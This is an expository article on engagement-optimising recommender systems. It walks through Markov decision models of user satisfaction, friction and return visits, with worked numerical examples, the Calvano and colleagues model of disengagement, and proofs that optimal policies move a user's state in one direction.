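# How engagement-optimising content selection steers a user's state over time, and what the optimal policies look like

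## How an app chooses content and why it looks ahead

A recommender system is software that selects what each user of an app or website sees from a large stock of items. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products, adverts or other people's accounts. Social networks, streaming services, search engines and online shops all run such systems. A large app usually runs several, with one for the main feed and others for notifications or for the related videos beside the current one.

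Engineers have mostly built content-selection systems to predict what a user will do next, such as click, watch or buy. But what a user sees today also affects how satisfied she is tomorrow and how strong her habit of opening the app becomes. Over longer periods, it can affect what she likes and believes. An app that depends on repeat visits therefore has a reason to choose content for its later effects too. Economists and computer scientists study that choice with models in which the user has a changing state and the app follows a policy, a rule for which content to show in each situation.

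### What happens at a visit

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides content selection into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a manageable set, using methods that need little computation. Ranking scores each item in that set for this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one source from filling the screen.

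The app's aims enter through the score. In the traditional design, a model predicts the probability that a user will take each of several actions, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. When X (formerly Twitter) released its ranking code in 2026, the trade publication PPC Land listed fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. If, for illustration, a like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −20, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. It ranks below a post with a smaller chance of a like and no chance of a report.

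All of these actions are engagement, which here means use of the app that the company can count, such as clicks, comments, visits and time spent. Companies also judge the whole system by broader measures of engagement. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are retention (whether users keep coming back) and time spent. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, ranks time spent in the app above every other measure.

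### Engagement, revenue and the user's interest

Advertising ties revenue loosely to engagement. A user who stays longer sees more adverts and leaves more data for targeting later ones. But a long advert that nobody can skip may earn more than anything else on the screen and still lose the app a visit, while a video the user loves may earn nothing directly.

The user's own interest is a third quantity, and engagement is an imperfect guide to it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a party guest who keeps eating from a bowl of snacks but hopes the host will move it. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill the bowl. In the paper's model, the platform has no profit motive and tries to do what is best for the user, but it still goes wrong because it treats impulsive choices as considered ones.

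The gap between what engages users and what they say they want varies with the content. In an experiment in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Twitter users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. They rated tweets chosen by the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from a chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Jonathan Stray, a recommender researcher at Berkeley, argued in defence of engagement in an interview with Tech Policy Press that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. That seems right as a presumption, though it is weakest for habits that people wish they did not have. For those cases, the brief on long-term value that accompanies the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025)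 suggests surveying users about regret and loss of self-control.

### A choice over two days

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical tool for choices with later effects. It has a state (the situation now), an action (what the decision-maker does), a reward (the immediate benefit of the action) and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the user got there.

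Suppose, with invented figures, that an app has two days left to run and a contented user has just opened it. The app can show her an annoying advert that earns 10 cents and leaves her annoyed, or a mild one that earns 6 cents and leaves her contented. A contented user comes back the next day with probability 0.9, an annoyed one with probability 0.3. The app multiplies revenue by a discount factor of 0.9 for each day it must wait.

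Dynamic programming solves such problems by working backwards from the end. Tomorrow is the last day, so the app has no later visits to lose and shows the annoying advert to anyone who turns up, earning 10 cents. A user who ends today contented is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 cents tomorrow, or 8.1 after discounting, and an annoyed user is worth 3 cents, or 2.7 after discounting. Showing the annoying advert today earns a total of 10 + 2.7 = 12.7 cents, and showing the mild one earns 6 + 8.1 = 14.1.

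A greedy policy always shows the content that earns the most now and ignores later effects, so it collects 12.7 cents. A policy that plans ahead earns 4 cents less today but collects 1.4 cents more overall.

The planner avoids the annoying advert only because an annoyed user is less likely to come back, and small changes in the figures reverse its choice. If the discount factor is below two thirds, the planner shows the annoying advert because tomorrow's visit counts for too little. It also shows that advert if an annoyed user comes back with a probability above about 46%, for example because her friends are all on the app and she has nowhere else to go.

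An app with no closing date has no last day to work back from. In its place the theory defines the value of a state x, written V(x), as the largest discounted revenue that the app can expect from x onwards, and requires the values of all states to fit together:

V(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + γ · E V(x′) ]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, x′ the next state, and E the average over possible next states. This equation is called the Bellman equation. One way to solve it is to guess all the values, put the guesses into the right-hand side, use the results as new guesses, and repeat. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the correct values.

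### Planning in running systems

In a real app, the transition probabilities are unknown and users have too many possible states to list. Reinforcement learning methods instead learn a policy from recorded, simulated or live interactions to maximise the discounted sum of rewards. Several companies have tried these methods for recommendation, mostly to maximise rewards within a single session.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Pinterest, uses the existing greedy model's predictions to simulate how users would respond, then trains a new policy in that simulation to maximise total reward over a session, which ends when the user exits. The state is a numerical profile of the user plus the last few items she saw and her reactions to them. In a live test on a video platform, the number of videos users watched for over ten seconds rose by 15.81%. *Session-Level Optimization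 for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) trains a music recommender on recorded listening and tests it offline. Its discount factor of 0.9 per track shows how short a "long-term" horizon can be, since a song ten tracks ahead counts about 35% as much as the present one, and a song 44 tracks ahead about 1%.

Kuaishou has developed a policy that plans beyond a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats the successive encounters between one user and one content author as the steps of the process, however far apart they are. The policy raises or lowers an author's ranking score to increase later clicks, follows and paid gifts, but does not pick items itself. Kuaishou tested it on a fifth of the users of its Kwai live-streaming feed, and revenue rose by 38.64%,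 with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily look far ahead, however. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou recommender with a reinforcement-learning stage. The company tested it on 5% of the traffic of feeds with 400 million daily users. Matveev and colleagues object that such training aligns the recommender with an existing scoring model and does not optimise long-term reward. The second version of OneRec also learns from real users' reactions, but its reward is based mainly on how long they play a video.

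A system can plan ahead without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, found return visits too rare, too delayed and too hard to trace to any one recommendation to use as a direct training target. Their Pinterest system instead looks for behaviour within a session that is associated with later return. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth qualified, but plain clicks did not, because more clicking went with less sustained use afterwards once the researchers controlled for how much a user had seen. Ordinary prediction models then estimate the discounted sum of the valuable actions that will follow each item, and the system includes this estimate in the item's ranking score. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search, related items and notifications.

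*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Given the trials at Kuaishou and Pinterest, that seems a little too cautious for session-long planning, but it is fairer for the longest horizons. As late as November 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from another Pinterest project, reported no known reinforcement-learning method at the company's scale that explicitly aimed at long-term return visits and also solved the problem of tracing those visits to their causes.

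### Users who leave, and users who come back

Early models of content selection assumed the user could not leave. The classical one is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each kind of content is an arm, and showing it is a pull that gives a random reward. The app has to learn which arm gives the best rewards without wasting too many pulls on the others. In this model, the user is always there for the next pull, whatever the last one was like. In some later versions, past pulls can change an arm's rewards, but they still don't affect whether the user stays.

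*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies users who can leave for good. In its example, an app offers articles from two categories to users of two hidden types, and users leave the first time they don't click. Type x, 40% of users, clicks on category 1 with probability 0.5 and on category 2 with probability 0.4. For type y, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. The first article is more likely to be clicked if it comes from category 2 (39.4% against 36.8%), so the best policy starts there, but it switches to category 1 at about the seventh article. It switches because each click on category 2 makes it slightly more likely that the user is type x, and type x users stay longest on category 1. A greedy policy, which considers only the next click, would not switch until the 21st article on these numbers, even if it updated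 its beliefs in the same way. The best policy gains only roughly a hundred-thousandth of a click per user over always showing category 2, so the example proves only that no fixed choice is best.

In that model the app is rewarded for each click, and clicks also keep the user on the app, so revenue and engagement cannot conflict. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each piece of content separate values for revenue and user experience, which may conflict, as they do for the annoying advert. A user who stops using the app may also return later, but the app can neither earn from her nor win her over while she is away.

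### Three meanings of "user state"

All of these models need a user state, a summary of past experience that determines how the user behaves next. The log of recent items in the Pinterest system stands in for something about the user herself, but researchers disagree about what. Suppose a user skips three cookery videos in a row. She may be fed up with the app, tired of cookery for this week, or no longer interested in cooking at all, and the log would be the same in each case.

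In the first reading, the state is the user's satisfaction, a running total of her good and bad experiences with the app as a whole. Calvano and colleagues use this reading. Satisfaction determines how likely she is to be using the app at the next step, but her tastes don't change.

The second reading covers habit and tiredness, which change how the user responds to the same content after repetition. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three effects from psychology. Mere exposure leads people to like what they meet often. Operant conditioning strengthens behaviour that has brought a reward. Hedonic adaptation makes a pleasure fade as people get used to it. The title uses "preference" for all three, which shows how easily the meanings are confused, and mere exposure in particular could fit this reading or the next.

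In the third reading, the state is what the user likes or believes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) represents preferences as a list of numbers that determines how much the user values any possible item. The list is part of a larger internal state, which changes after each set of recommendations and contains all the information about the past that helps predict her long-term behaviour. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives the user an inborn profile and a current one that drifts towards whatever she consumes, which makes her more likely to choose similar items next time. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly treat political opinion as a quantity that recommendations shift and that then influences the next recommendations.

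## A model of a user whose engagement rises and falls with what the app shows

The model of Calvano and colleagues describes one user and one app over a series of time steps. A step can be a day or a single swipe, and stopping can mean closing the app for the evening or deleting it, since the mathematics is the same in each case. Here, a step is a day and a visit is a day on which the user opens the app.

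### One day in the model

The user visits on the first day. At every visit the app shows her one item from its stock. Item i earns the app revenue R_i and changes her satisfaction by E_i. Both can be random. For example, the same joke may amuse her one day and irritate her the next. Either can also be negative. A discount voucher costs the app money but pleases her, while a long advert earns money but annoys her.

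The user state x is the sum of all these effects so far. It starts at 0, and each item moves it from x to x + E_i. The new total determines how likely she is to use the app the next day:

- If she visited today, she visits tomorrow with probability f(x).
- If she was away today, she visits tomorrow with probability (1 − c)f(x).

Here f is the demand function, which never falls as x rises, and c is friction, a number between 0 and 1.

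While the user is away, the app earns nothing and her state does not change. On each later day she returns or stays away by chance.

The annoying and mild adverts from the earlier two-day example fit this form. The annoying one has R = 10 cents and E = −1, and the mild one has R = 6 cents and E = 0. A contented user is at x = 0, where f(0) = 0.9, and one annoying advert moves her to x = −1, where f(−1) = 0.3.

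The app chooses its policy π to maximise expected discounted revenue,

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r_t is the revenue on day t (zero if she is away) and γ is the discount factor. Average revenue per day might seem a more natural target for a patient company, but some policies have no long-run average. Calvano and colleagues construct one for a user who never leaves. It alternates between an item that earns 1 and an item that loses 1, and each run is three times as long as the one before. The average so far swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 for ever. The discounted sum, by contrast, is always finite.

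The term "demand function" comes from economics, where demand is the quantity that customers buy at a given price. The model is closest to that meaning when the app sells groceries and the "item" is the price it sets. A higher price earns more now but leaves the shopper less satisfied. She decides whether to come back based on the prices she has already seen, whereas in the textbook account of demand she would respond only to today's price.

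This dependence on the whole past also separates the model from the earlier one with departing users. In the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, a user's chance of leaving depends only on the latest article and her fixed type. If the app knows her type in that model, showing one category forever is optimal, because nothing about her changes. When satisfaction accumulates, the best content may change over time, even if the app knows the user perfectly.

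### What friction stands for

At c = 0, a user who was away yesterday is as likely to visit today as an equally satisfied user who visited yesterday. At c = 1, a user who misses one day never returns. Most apps presumably lie in between.

Calvano and colleagues suggest several things that affect friction. A phone app that sends notifications has less friction than a website that can't, because notifications reach people who have stopped looking. A network that people need for work may have less than one they use for fun. Competitors can also raise friction. In an example about Instagram, rival apps become more addictive, and a user who skips a day is then half as likely to open Instagram the next day as she would otherwise have been (30% instead of 60%, say), which corresponds to c = 0.5.

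Notifications enter the model only through c, as a fixed feature of the app. In the model, the app does not choose when to send them or what to put in them. This is a significant simplification, because companies select notifications with the same kind of software that selects the feed.

### Waiting as extra discounting

The app has to plan for a user who comes and goes at random, and its choices affect the odds. The paper's central theorem removes her absences from the problem by showing that the app earns exactly what it would earn from a user who was always present, if it discounted future revenue more heavily in states where the real user would be likely to stay away for a long time.

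The proof starts by ignoring the days without a visit, since they bring in no revenue. Revenue from the nth visit is discounted by a factor of γ for each day since the first visit. The number of days is the sum of the waits between visits, so the total discount is a product with one factor, γ^w, for each wait of w days. This factor is γ if the user returns the next day and γ³ if she skips two days first.

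How long she stays away depends only on chance and the state in which she left, so the app can replace each γ^w with its average value for that state.

A short calculation gives this average. Suppose that the user's next visit will earn exactly one cent, and write q = (1 − c)f(x) for the daily chance that an absent user returns. Let A be the present value of that cent on a day when she is away. Tomorrow she either returns, and the cent is worth its full value, or stays away, and it is worth A again. Either way the app waits a day, so

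A = γ[ q + (1 − q)A ], which gives A = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

Now take a day on which she is using the app. Tomorrow she visits with probability f(x), and the cent is worth 1. Otherwise she is away, and it is worth A. Today's value of the cent is therefore γ times

f̃(x) = f(x) + (1 − f(x))A.

This f̃, the modified demand function, is the ordinary chance of a visit tomorrow plus a credit for visits that come late. Calvano and colleagues derive the same formula from the probability distribution of the wait. Their printed proof swaps the chances of coming and not coming in that distribution and has c where 1 − c belongs, but the final formula is correct.

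With f̃ in hand, total revenue becomes

J(π) = E[ Σₙ rₙ · γf̃(x₂) · γf̃(x₃) ⋯ γf̃(xₙ) ],

where rₙ is now the revenue from the nth visit and xₙ the state in which the user arrives for it. The first visit has no discount.

Suppose the app shows the mild advert and then the annoying one, with γ = 0.9. The user is in state 0 on her second visit and state −1 on her third. Under full friction, revenue from the second visit counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its face value, and revenue from the third counts for 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%. With no friction, revenue from the third visit counts for about 65%, because an annoyed user still comes back fairly soon.

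The averaging step works only if the app chooses content based solely on the user's state. If it instead gave a present to anyone who returned after a month, the revenue from a visit would depend on the length of the wait before it, and averaging the waits separately would no longer work. Calvano and colleagues therefore state the theorem for stationary policies, which ignore dates and absences. They lose nothing by this restriction, as the next section explains.

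The two problems yield the same revenue, but their visits can fall on different days. The imaginary ever-present user's tenth visit may correspond to day ten or day three hundred for the real user. Finding how often people actually use the app requires going back to f and c.

### The modified demand function

Some algebra puts the formula in a more compact form:

f̃(x) = (1 − γc)f(x) / [ 1 − γ + γ(1 − c)f(x) ].

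With full friction (c = 1), this reduces to f(x), because a user who misses a day never comes back, so there are no late visits to count. With no friction (c = 0), it becomes f(x) / [1 − γ(1 − f(x))]. In both cases f̃ rises with f, so a more satisfied user is worth at least as much to the app as a less satisfied one.

For a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that a current user visits tomorrow, f | f̃ with no friction (c = 0) | f̃ with c = 0.5 | f̃ with full friction (c = 1) |
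|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.379 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.811 | 0.702 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9375 | 0.892 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.9 |

A direct calculation confirms the row for f = 0.6. Suppose that every visit earns one cent and leaves the user's state unchanged. With no friction, she visits on each later day with probability 0.6, whatever she did the day before. Total discounted revenue is then 1 + 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4 cents. The theorem gives the same total as a series in which each term is 0.9 × 0.9375 = 0.84375 times the previous one, since 1 / (1 − 0.84375) = 6.4. With full friction, the ratio drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and revenue from the same user falls to 2.17 cents.

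The theorem averages the discount factors for the possible waits, and a wait that never ends contributes zero. Discounting by the average wait would be wrong. Under full friction the user may never return, so the average wait is infinite, and discounting by it would give all her future visits zero value even though she returns the next day 60% of the time.

The discount factor γ appears inside f̃ as well as in front of it, so the value of f̃ for a given user depends on how patient the app is. If γ is close to 0, late visits are worth almost nothing and f̃ is close to f. As γ approaches 1, f̃ approaches 1 for any user who has some chance of returning. With no friction and f = 0.6, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises f̃ from 0.9375 to 0.993. A very patient app therefore loses little from a temporary absence, though it still loses from a permanent departure. This gives friction a large effect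 on what the app aims for, and a later section describes cases where the effect is not the expected one.

### Solving the simpler problem

The Bellman equation for the ever-present user is

V(x) = max over items i of E[ R_i + γf̃(x + E_i) · V(x + E_i) ].

This equation differs from the standard one only in that the discount factor is not constant, because the item the app shows now changes how much it discounts everything afterwards. An annoying advert doesn't reduce today's revenue, but it reduces the weight of all later revenue.

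Standard dynamic programming assumes a constant discount factor, so its results do not automatically apply here. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) extends them to discount factors that vary with outside conditions, such as economic shocks. The factor may even exceed 1 for a while, as long as the expected product of the factors over enough periods falls below 1. The paper's theorem does not cover cases like this one, where the decision-maker's own actions change the factor. But Stachurski and Zhang point out that economists already use such factors, for instance in models where people's patience depends on their consumption, and that traditional methods suffice if the factor stays strictly below 1.

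The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for the case with actions, which is that the discount factor stays at or below some fixed number less than 1 for every combination of state, action and next state. The app's problem meets this condition because f̃, an average of discounts for days missed, cannot exceed 1, so γf̃ never exceeds γ. With bounded revenues, repeated guessing still converges to the right values.

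A risk of departure can also act like a discount in a model with no discount factor. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study sessions that end as soon as the user dislikes an item. The expected number of likes is again a sum of products, this time of the probabilities that she likes each item in turn, and they describe these probabilities as an implicit discount. Their users never return, which corresponds to full friction. The state in their model, however, is the app's belief about the user's type, and the user herself does not change.

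### What the model assumes

The model summarises a user's history in a single number, her satisfaction. Two good experiences and two equally bad ones cancel out in any order, and an irritation from years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Time away from the app doesn't lessen a grievance or weaken a habit. Satisfaction affects only whether she visits, not an item's R and E, so she never tires of a favourite.

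Since the demand function never falls, the model excludes users who stay away because they have had enough or the app has become too absorbing. Later sections cover models with changing tastes and with satiation. The user in this model also responds only to what the app has already shown her, without considering what it is likely to show her next or why. This seems reasonable for someone scrolling through videos but less so for a subscriber deciding whether to renew.

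In this model, the app has access to the average revenue and effect of every item, to f, and to how each item changed the user's satisfaction. Real companies cannot observe satisfaction directly and have to rely on stand-ins, such as the signs Pinterest looks for that a user will return later.

Knowing f on average across users is not enough either, as an example from Keinan and Ben-Porat shows. Half of an app's users are of one type and half of another, and the app cannot tell them apart. The first type likes category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79, while the second type likes them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.81. The app collects about 9.6 likes per user if it always shows category 1 and about 4.0 if it always shows category 2, even though on average only 52.5% of users like an item from category 1 and 80% like one from category 2. Most users of the second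 type leave at once when shown category 1, but those of the first type stay for 19 likes on average. An app that put the average probability of 52.5% into the formula would have predicted about 1.1 likes. Expected likes depend on products of staying probabilities, so the few users who stay very long raise the total far more than they raise the average probability.

In a separate part of the paper, Calvano and colleagues relax the assumption about f. Users arrive one after another with unknown demand functions, and the app fixes a policy for each user and learns only the total revenue that results. Suppose the app has three items: one that raises satisfaction, one that lowers it and one that leaves it unchanged. As more users arrive, its average revenue per user comes to match or exceed that of the best single policy for all users. With a continuous range of items, the app is guaranteed only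 about half that revenue. Both results require a linear trade-off between revenue and satisfaction.

### Variations on the model

Calvano and colleagues say their results extend directly to several other versions of the model, though they give no general proof. The claim is safest for versions with other kinds of friction. For example, an absence might subtract a fixed amount from the chance of a visit instead of scaling it down, or the chance might shrink with every further day away. In both cases, the time until the user returns still depends only on the state in which they left, so the same argument produces a modified demand function with a different formula. The second variant also fixes a weakness in the basic model, in which someone who has been gone for a year is as likely to return tomorrow as someone gone for two days.

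Satisfaction can also be a list of numbers, for example one for news and one for friends' posts, as long as the demand function never falls when any of them rises. The theorem on waiting still holds unchanged. It is less clear whether the later result, that the best policy moves the user in one direction, still holds, since one number may rise while another falls.

The state could instead be the average of past experiences rather than their sum, which suits a shopper who judges a store by its typical prices. But a new experience changes the average a lot after two visits and hardly at all after a thousand. The app therefore also has to track the number of visits, and a policy based on the average alone may no longer be optimal.

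Their third alternative is a discounted sum. As written, its weights shrink with each visit, so the earliest experiences count most and late ones count very little. If the sum modelled a fading memory, the old total would instead shrink by a fixed percentage at each visit, and the new experience would then be added at full weight. That version needs no count of visits, because the next state depends only on the old total and the new experience.

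## Why the best policy looks only at the current state and moves it one way

In the model of Calvano and colleagues, an app can choose content optimally using only the user's current state x, without the rest of her recorded history. If revenue and satisfaction also trade off at a fixed rate, the app can earn as much as possible while moving x in only one direction. It gains nothing by building up a user's goodwill to exploit later, or by upsetting her and then winning her back.

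### Why the rest of the history does not matter

Suppose two users are on the app today, both at x = 2. One has visited every day for a year, while the other has just returned after leaving for a month following some bad experiences. If the app shows both the same item, their states change in the same way and they are equally likely to visit tomorrow. The same holds at every later visit, so any plan for one user would earn just as much, on average, from the other. The most the app can earn from here on, V(x), is therefore the same for both.

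The remaining step is to find a rule that earns V(x) and uses only x. Let g(x) be an item that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at state x. If the app follows g for n visits and then collects the value V of the state the user has reached, its total is exactly V(x) for every n, by the Bellman equation. Everything collected after n visits has a weight of at most γⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so following g forever also earns V(x). No other policy earns more, even one that uses dates or picks items at random.

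Calvano and colleagues reach the same result with a shorter argument. They write the model as a Markov decision process whose state consists of x and whether the user is on the app. They cite a standard theorem that, for any policy in such a process, some stationary policy without randomness earns at least as much. The app chooses nothing while the user is away, so such a policy is a rule that picks one item for each x.

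A welcome-back present for users who have been away for a month therefore brings no extra revenue in this model. The app can give the present only after a user has returned, and the present can't have motivated her return because users in the model don't anticipate what the app will do. If they did, the app could gain by promising such presents and delivering them.

History also matters when the app is unsure what type of user it has, but only as evidence about the user's type. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a recommender may use its whole record of what a user engaged with, but its best choice depends only on the probabilities it now assigns to the possible types. Adding those probabilities to the state makes the best policy stationary again. However, the one-way result below requires the state to be a single number, and this expanded state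 is not.

### When a best policy exists

The argument assumed that some item attains the maximum. Calvano and colleagues give three conditions and state that any one of them is enough:

- The app has a finite number of items.
- Each item has a fixed, non-random effect on satisfaction.
- The items form a closed and bounded range, and the probabilities of their effects vary continuously from one item to the next.

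Any real catalogue meets the first condition. The second is not quite enough by itself. Suppose that f is 0.3 at states up to and including 0 and 0.9 at states above 0, and that extra satisfaction reduces revenue. The app then earns more the closer it keeps the user to 0, as long as she stays above it. Keeping her at 0.01 earns more than keeping her at 0.02, and 0.001 is better still, but at 0 itself f drops to 0.3. So no policy is best, even though nothing about the items is random. The published proof misses such cases because it doesn't account for the fact that an item with a better effect may earn less. The problem disappears in the linear setting below if f takes its higher value at the threshold itself, as it does in the step functions the paper uses later.

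It matters little in practice if no optimum exists, because at each state the app can choose an item that comes within a small margin m of the highest total it can approach. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses this method to obtain stationary policies as close to optimal as desired. Each visit loses at most m, so the total loss is at most m(1 + γ + γ² + …) = m / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01 cents, the total loss is at most 0.1 cents.

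All of this relies on discounting. The earlier policy whose average revenue never converges is stationary. Both of its items raise satisfaction by 1, so x counts the visits and determines when to switch items.

### Trading satisfaction for revenue at a fixed rate

Calvano and colleagues prove the one-way result in what they call the linear setting. The app can choose any item i between −K and K. Item i

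- earns C_R + i, and
- moves the user from x to x + C_E − i.

Each extra cent of revenue lowers the user's satisfaction by one unit. The constant C_R is at least zero. C_E lies between 0 and K and is the satisfaction the user gains from an item with i = 0. An item with i = C_E leaves her state unchanged. The demand function does not have to be linear.

It is easier to think of the app as choosing the next state, y, instead of the item. Moving the user from x to y requires the item i = C_E + x − y, which earns C_R + C_E + x − y. The Bellman equation becomes

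V(x) = C_R + C_E + x + max over y of [ γf̃(y)V(y) − y ],

where y can be anything from x − (K − C_E) to x + (K + C_E). The expression in brackets, which I will write as G(y), does not contain x. All users therefore share one ranking of possible next states, and x determines only which of them are within reach. As x rises, this window of reachable states slides upwards without changing its width.

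Suppose, for example, that a user at 0 or above visits the next day with probability 0.9 and a user below 0 with probability 0.3. Friction is full, so f̃ = f, and γ = 0.9. Let C_R = 6 cents, C_E = 0 and K = 14, so that items earn between −8 and 20 cents. Keeping a contented user at 0 earns 6 cents a visit, worth 6 / (1 − 0.81) = 31.6 cents in total. Showing an annoyed user the 20-cent item for ever earns 20 / (1 − 0.27) = 27.4 cents. The best choices are:

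| State today | States within reach | Best next state | Revenue today (cents) | Total discounted revenue (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −20 to 8 | −20 | 20 | 27.4 |
| −5 | −19 to 9 | −19 | 20 | 27.4 |
| −4 | −18 to 10 | 0 | 2 | 27.6 |
| 0 | −14 to 14 | 0 | 6 | 31.6 |
| 6 | −8 to 20 | 0 | 12 | 37.6 |

The best next state never falls as today's state rises.

### Why paths never cross or turn round

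The same is true for any demand function in the linear setting, as long as the app breaks ties by choosing the item that earns more now, which is the one that leads to the lower state.

To see why, suppose Ann is in a lower state than Beth, but the app moves Ann to a state a and Beth to a lower state b. Ann could also reach b, because b is below a and above the bottom of Beth's window, which is higher than the bottom of Ann's. Beth could also reach a, because a is above b and below the top of Ann's window, which is lower than the top of Beth's. The app chose a for Ann, so G(a) is at least G(b), and it chose b for Beth, so G(b) is at least G(a). G(a) and G(b) must therefore be equal. But the app breaks ties by picking the lower state, so it would have moved Ann to b, not a. Ann therefore never overtakes Beth, at this visit or any later one.

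A single user's path cannot reverse direction either. Suppose the app moves Ann from state 1 to state 3 in one visit, and Beth starts at 3. Ann started below Beth, so she cannot be above her after one visit each, which means Beth is now at 3 or higher. Since the policy is stationary, Ann's next visit takes her from 3 to the state Beth reached, so she does not fall. The same comparison applies to every later visit, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that a path that starts by falling never rises.

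This last step would fail if the best policy depended on the date. If advertisers paid double every December, the app might build up goodwill in the autumn and use it up before Christmas. Chance can also make a user's state change direction. If each item's effect includes the same kind of randomness, the app still aims no lower for a user in a higher state, but a bad joke can lower her state while the app is trying to raise it.

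The argument holds whatever the shape of f, even if users visit less once they are very satisfied, as long as a best item exists at each state. It depends much more on the trade-off between revenue and satisfaction. Paths still do not cross if revenue has diminishing returns, so that each further unit of lost satisfaction brings in less revenue than the one before. The general condition is that aiming for a higher next state is at least as attractive from a higher current state as from a lower one. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) calls this condition increasing differences.

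This condition can fail when the catalogue has no good item between the extremes. Suppose an app has three items: a gift that earns nothing and raises satisfaction by 1, a dull video that earns 1 cent and has no effect on satisfaction, and a long advert that earns 10 cents and lowers satisfaction by 1. The user starts at state 0, always comes back while her state is 0 or above, and leaves for good once it is lower. With γ = 0.9, showing her the dull video for ever earns 10 cents, and so does showing the advert at once and losing her. Alternating between the gift and the advert earns 9 / (1 − 0.81) = 47.4 cents and moves her state back and forth between 0 and 1. If the app acquires an item that earns 5 cents without affecting satisfaction, showing it for ever earns 50 cents, which is better than alternating. The one-way result is therefore most plausible for apps that can finely adjust the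 trade-off between earnings and satisfaction, for instance by changing the number or length of adverts.

### The general result for a single changing number

Economists have met the same pattern in many problems where a decision-maker steers one number over time and the rules do not depend on the date. In continuous time, the task is to choose a path x(t) that maximises

∫₀^∞ L(x, ẋ) e^(−rt) dt,

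where ẋ is the speed at which the state changes, L is the rate of earnings at that state and speed, and r is the discount rate.

Hartl (1987), in *A simple proof of the monotonicity of the state trajectories*, gave a short argument that optimal paths in such problems never reverse direction. A continuous path that reverses must pass through some state twice, once in each direction. The stretch between the two passes is a loop. Let A be the value of everything after the loop, measured from when the loop ends. The value from the start of the loop is then B = ℓ + dA, where ℓ is what the loop earns and d < 1 is the discount factor for the time it takes.

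If A is greater than B, removing the loop improves the path. If B is greater than A, going round the loop twice is worth ℓ + dB, which is more than ℓ + dA = B, so adding a loop improves the path. A best path can therefore contain a loop only if A = B, and then the path without the loop is just as good. If there is only one best path, it cannot contain a loop.

But many problems have several best paths. Jaakkola and Wagener (2025), in *Monotone optimal trajectories*, replace the assumption of a unique best path with a condition on L and some technical assumptions, such as a limit on speed. If L is concave in speed, at least one best path is monotone. Concavity means that a steady speed earns at least as much as a mixture of faster and slower speeds with the same average. If the steady speed always earns more, every best path is monotone.

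Their proof builds on Hartl's loops. Since adding a loop to an optimal path doesn't make it worse, the decision-maker can repeat a small loop near the turning point forever, and then use smaller and smaller loops. In the limit, the state stands still. Concavity ensures that standing still is at least as good as the tiny loops, so a path that moves one way and then stops is also optimal. Other optimal paths may still turn. For example, if L is always zero, every path is equally good.

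The linear setting is a borderline case because, before discounting, a steady change in satisfaction earns exactly as much as an uneven one. Calvano and colleagues therefore need a tie-breaking rule, and they prove only that at least one optimal policy is monotone.

Jaakkola and Wagener's theorem does not directly cover the app's problem, which has separate visits and a discount that varies with the user's state. Hartl's argument still works with a varying discount, because d is a fixed number for any given loop, but it fails with separate visits. In the example with the gift and the advert, the user jumps between 0 and 1 without passing through the states in between, and cutting out one round trip leaves the same path. With separate visits, the comparison between Ann and Beth replaces Hartl's loops.

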